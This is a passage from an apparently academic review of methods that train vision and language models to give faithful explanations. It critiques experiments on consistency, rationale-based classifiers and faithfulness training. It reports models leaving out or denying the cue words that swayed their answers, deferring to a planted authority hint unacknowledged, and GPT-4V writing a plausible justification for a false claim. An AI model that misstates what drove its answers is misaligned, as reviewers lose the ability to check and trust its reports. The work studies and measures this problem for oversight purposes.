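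| Winoground, second caption | LLaVA | 0.8, 0.8, 98.7 | 50.5, 65.0, 52.5 |

On the easy A-OKVQA questions, LLaVA's agreement rose by 8.3 points, while its label-first accuracy rose by only 2.6. Liang and colleagues fairly conclude that training on explanations mainly makes answers more stable on this dataset, but this doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful.

The last row shows why. The correct answer to every question in that part of Winoground was the second picture, and the untrained LLaVA nearly always chose the first. Its two answers matched 98.7% of the time, and 0.8% of them were right. The rationale rarely changed the label because the model was choosing by position. When training reduced this bias, accuracy rose and agreement between the two answers fell to 52.5%.

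A model that ignored its rationales and took every label straight from the picture would get perfect agreement, while one that used them might do worse on the test, because writing a rationale first would sometimes change its answer. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL may be an example of the second kind, since its F1 on contradictions was 27 points higher when it wrote the rationale first.

Training could raise agreement in at least two ways unrelated to the reasons. It rewarded the same label in both orders, so the two answers had to agree more often. It also taught the required output format. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL in particular often broke the format when it wrote the rationale first, for instance by replying that none of the options was right. Fine-tuning removed nearly all such errors. The new agreement was also not all on correct answers. If it had been, LLaVA's two accuracies on the easy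 questions would have risen by a combined 8.3 points or more, unless other answers got worse, but they rose by 4.7.

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, LLaVA is shown a picture of orange vehicles at an airport and asked what they are for. After training, it correctly answered "air traffic" whether it gave the label or the explanation first, so this counts as a success on the test. But when it gave the label first, it explained that the vehicles are shuttles used to transport passengers.

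Liang and colleagues compared trained models only with untrained ones. They didn't train a model on the same questions with labels alone, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the rise in accuracy or agreement came from the rationales. For example, LLaVA's rationale-first F1 on the "neutral" label of e-SNLI-VE rose from 14.2 to 67.6, but training on labels alone could plausibly have taught the model when to use that label.

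### Image classifiers that must give the right reason

Some researchers score the label and the reason together. Their classifiers start from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the category name that matches it best, and it can choose a reason from a list in the same way. Each answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the label is right and whether the reason is right.

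Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues (2024), in *ECOR*, compared two ways of training CLIP to do both. An earlier method, DROR, matches each picture with a single sentence of the form "This is a photo of a castle because there is a tall wall." ECOR splits the task in two. It first estimates which reasons are visible in image I, then which category c is likely given a reason r:

p(c, r | I) = p(r | I) × p(c | r, I)

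These are the results on SUN, a collection of scenes such as oceans and castles. The last two columns are sums of the published groups.

| Method | Both right | Label right | Reason right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.9% | 25.2% | 12.2% |
| DROR | 6.7% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| ECOR | 17.0% | 40.3% | 31.9% |
| Label and reason predicted separately | 14.5% | 40.4% | 28.0% |

DROR made the reasons much better but the labels much worse, while ECOR improved both. Predicting the label and the reason separately matched ECOR's label accuracy, so the improvement in labels did not depend on using the reasons to choose them. On four smaller datasets, separate prediction also got both the label and the reason right more often than ECOR did. Rasekh and colleagues still reject separate prediction because the reason plays no part in choosing the label. Their objection is sound, and it means that a high score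 for getting both right is not evidence that the reasons are faithful.

The CLIP baseline was also probably not trained at all. Rasekh and colleagues describe it as trained with labels only, but its scores on a given test were the same whether the training data were everyday objects or scenes. If it was untrained, ordinary training on labels might account for much of ECOR's gain. On ImageNet, ECOR's label accuracy was lower than CLIP's (39.2% against 43.4%), though it got more pairs right (8.9% against 0.7%).

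The "right" reasons came from GPT-3, which suggested visual features for each category. The dataset's builders then searched the web for pictures of each category with each feature. Each picture has only one official reason, so naming a castle's tower would count as wrong if the search had been for its walls. In *Multi-Rationale Explainable Object Recognition via Contrastive Conditional Inference*, Rasekh, Kazemi Ranjbar and Gottschalk (2025) corrected this by using an object detector to find about three reasons per picture. They also introduced a method that compares each category with the picture and several reasons at once.

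The paper that introduces the new method claims the best results for both labels and reasons, but its figures support the claim only for reasons. After training on CIFAR-100, a collection of images of everyday objects and animals, the new method scored 28.5% for correct labels with correct reasons, compared with 9.5% for DROR, but its label accuracy was 79.0%, compared with DROR's 88.1%. On ImageNet, label accuracy was 41.5% for the new method and 60.3% for DROR. Across the six collections, the new method's label accuracy was clearly lower than DROR's on four and roughly equal on the other two.

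Li and colleagues reported improvements in both with a different approach. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet together with GPT-4's lists of clues. For each clue, they computed a heat map showing which parts of the picture contributed to the match. Training pushed the heat maps for different clues apart, so that those for "beak" and "tail" couldn't both cover the whole bird. It also required the highlighted parts, taken together, to match the category.

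They then tested the model on nine other collections without further training. Average accuracy was 70.5% for the original CLIP, 63.0% for CLIP fine-tuned in the ordinary way with the same text, and 73.1% for the new method. The advertised gain of 10.1 points is measured against the fine-tuned model, which had become less accurate than the original. The gain over the original is 2.6 points. The overlap between the heat maps and the actual positions of birds' body parts rose from 14.4% to 21.9%.

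That overlap measures plausibility, since people decided where the beak is. Another test gives better evidence of faithfulness. In it, the model chose the category whose list of concepts best matched the picture. Replacing the concepts with random strings lowered the new model's accuracy from 70.5% to 68.3%, but raised the ordinary fine-tuned model's accuracy from 67.5% to 68.6%. So the meaning of the concepts had some effect on the new model's labels and no useful effect on the ordinary model's.

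### Choosing training explanations by plausibility

Chen and colleagues had people rate 350 explanations on each of four tasks, and found that plausible explanations usually came with correct labels:

| Task | Correct when plausible | Correct when implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is nonsense (ComVE) | 96.8% | 78.9% |
| Whether a post is offensive (SBIC) | 91.8% | 56.4% |
| Natural language inference (e-SNLI) | 93.8% | 88.9% |
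| Commonsense questions (ECQA) | 77.2% | 47.6% |

This suggested a way to enlarge a small training set. ZARA first trains a model on 48 examples with labels and human rationales. The model then labels and explains 350 new inputs, and three existing inference models estimate how plausible each explanation is. Suppose the model picks "I drove my computer to the gas station" as the nonsensical sentence and explains, "You can't drive a computer." The explanation counts as plausible if the inference models find that it contradicts the sentence. ZARA adds the highest-scoring examples to the training set and retrains the model from its original weights.

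With a model of 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 4.7 points on ComVE, 4.4 on SBIC, 2.1 on e-SNLI and 4.1 on ECQA. The smallest model, with 200 million parameters, lost 1.9 points on ECQA. Chen and colleagues did not test adding examples chosen only for the model's high confidence in their labels, so the explanations may not have been necessary. On e-SNLI, the filter's three inference models had already been trained on a large labelled collection for the same task, so they could recognise many wrong labels without much help from the explanation.

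ZARA made labels more accurate in most cases, but there is little sign that it improved the explanations. Chen and colleagues present the rise in BERTScore as an improvement in the explanations, but the score rose roughly in proportion to accuracy. On ComVE, for example, the largest model's BERTScore went from 81.0 to 85.9 with the extra training, while the score divided by accuracy went from 0.91 to 0.92. This ratio changed by less than 0.01 on all four tasks and at all three model sizes. Explanations of wrong labels probably score zero, so BERTScore rises automatically when more labels are right. The human ratings don't show whether the explanations improved, because the annotators rated only explanations from before the extra training.

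### Training explanations to match the model's behaviour

A training target for faithfulness has to come from the model being trained, because the same explanation can be true of one model and false of another. Doi and colleagues built such targets by deleting each word w from an input x and measuring how much less probable the model's own label ŷ became:

influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

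Suppose that removing "hate" from "I hate waking up early" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.40, while removing "early" lowers it to 0.93. Each word's influence is the drop in probability, 0.55 for "hate" and 0.02 for "early", so "hate" becomes the target explanation. The researchers trained two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations for each setting. For comparison, they trained others on correct labels alone.

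These are the shares of one-word explanations from the smaller model that passed the deletion test:

| Training | Sentiment | Inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| Correct labels | 12.6% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| Explanations from the model's behaviour | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |

Doi and colleagues also tested two other styles of explanation, in which the model blanks out the decisive word or changes it to reverse the label. Across both models, three tasks and three styles, training on explanations produced more faithful explanations than no training in 15 of 18 cases, and than label-only training in 16. Training in one style also tended to improve explanations in the others. Accuracy on the tasks did not change significantly.

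The 30% pass rate on sentiment is close to the 34.2% for the explanations constructed for training. Both are low because in most sentences no single word can reverse the label. This also makes the result for news topics harder to interpret. Label-only training roughly halved the pass rate there for both models and all three styles. Its explanations may have become less faithful, or its labels may have come to depend on more words, so that deleting one seldom changed the label.

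Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning to make models' written explanations more faithful. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If Jordan "secretly" stays late, the model might answer that Jordan wants to take credit, and a faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an inserted word that changed the answer or omitted one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

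They measure the correlation, over the whole test set, between whether an inserted word changed the model's answer and whether its explanation mentioned that word. A model that always mentions the inserted word, or never does, scores zero. After training, the correlation was 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer. If the models wrongly mentioned a word as often as they wrongly left one out, these correlations would mean that they were right about 77% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

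The researchers also inserted hints, such as a teacher's opinion about the answer. They report higher correlations for these, 0.664 and 0.607, but give the same figures for a different training method, so at least one pair may be a mistake.

That other method was supervised training to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed the answer. It worked well on random words, where the correlation for Llama rose from about zero to 0.537. But learning to detect these influences did not reliably lead the models to disclose them. When explaining an answer, they still tended to leave out the words they had learned to identify, or to deny that those words mattered.

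Before training, Cheah and colleagues labeled which insertions were influential, and they acknowledge that they didn't update these labels as the model changed. Some of the measured gain could therefore come from the model's answers changing to fit the old labels. They also didn't measure accuracy or plausibility after training. Their test looks only for forms of the inserted word, so an explanation saying that the word "secretly" made no difference would still count as mentioning it. Training on words transferred weakly to hints for Llama (0.178) and not for Qwen.

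Hase and Potts trained much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, on reasoning written before the answer. They added cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". Reasoning counts as faithful if an observer can use it to predict what the model would answer without the cue. When the reasoning fails this test, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence and is trained on the rewritten version. This method was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

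They scored the observer by

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

so an observer that always suspected the cue would get zero. On natural language inference, training raised this score by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The larger models they tested were no more faithful than the smaller ones at first, but gained more from training. The benefit did not extend to cues that argue against an answer instead of for one. For ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The models seem to have learned to disclose certain influences much more than to explain their answers in general.

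### What a reviewer can learn from an explanation

People often read explanations to decide whether to accept a label. In an example from Li and colleagues, GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, generated the false statement that a truck's cab door was closed. The accompanying explanation was that the door lined up with the cab, with no gaps or shadows to suggest it was open. A reviewer without the picture would have no reason to doubt this, and might trust the wrong label more than if it had come with no explanation.

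Chen and colleagues' ratings give a rough idea of how often this could happen. On the commonsense questions, 22.8% of the plausible explanations supported wrong answers. If the rated sample was about as accurate as the model was overall (65.9%), then around 62% of all its explanations were plausible, and roughly four in ten of its wrong answers came with a plausible explanation. A reviewer who rejected only answers with implausible explanations would miss those but catch the other six in ten, which is still better than accepting everything.

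Training on rationales could stop plausibility from helping reviewers tell right labels from wrong ones. This would happen if the student learned to write equally convincing explanations for both, even if it also became slightly more accurate. A direct test would be to show reviewers the same right and wrong labels with and without explanations, and count how many wrong ones they accept in each case.

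As with "The picture is grey", a faithful explanation can help even when the reason it gives is bad. Hase and Potts trained their models only to admit deferring to the professor, not to stop doing it, but a reviewer who reads the admission knows to check the answer independently. Faithfulness also has a practical drawback. Cheah and colleagues found that their models learned to write shorter explanations, which were less likely to mention something irrelevant but may leave out context that a reviewer needs.
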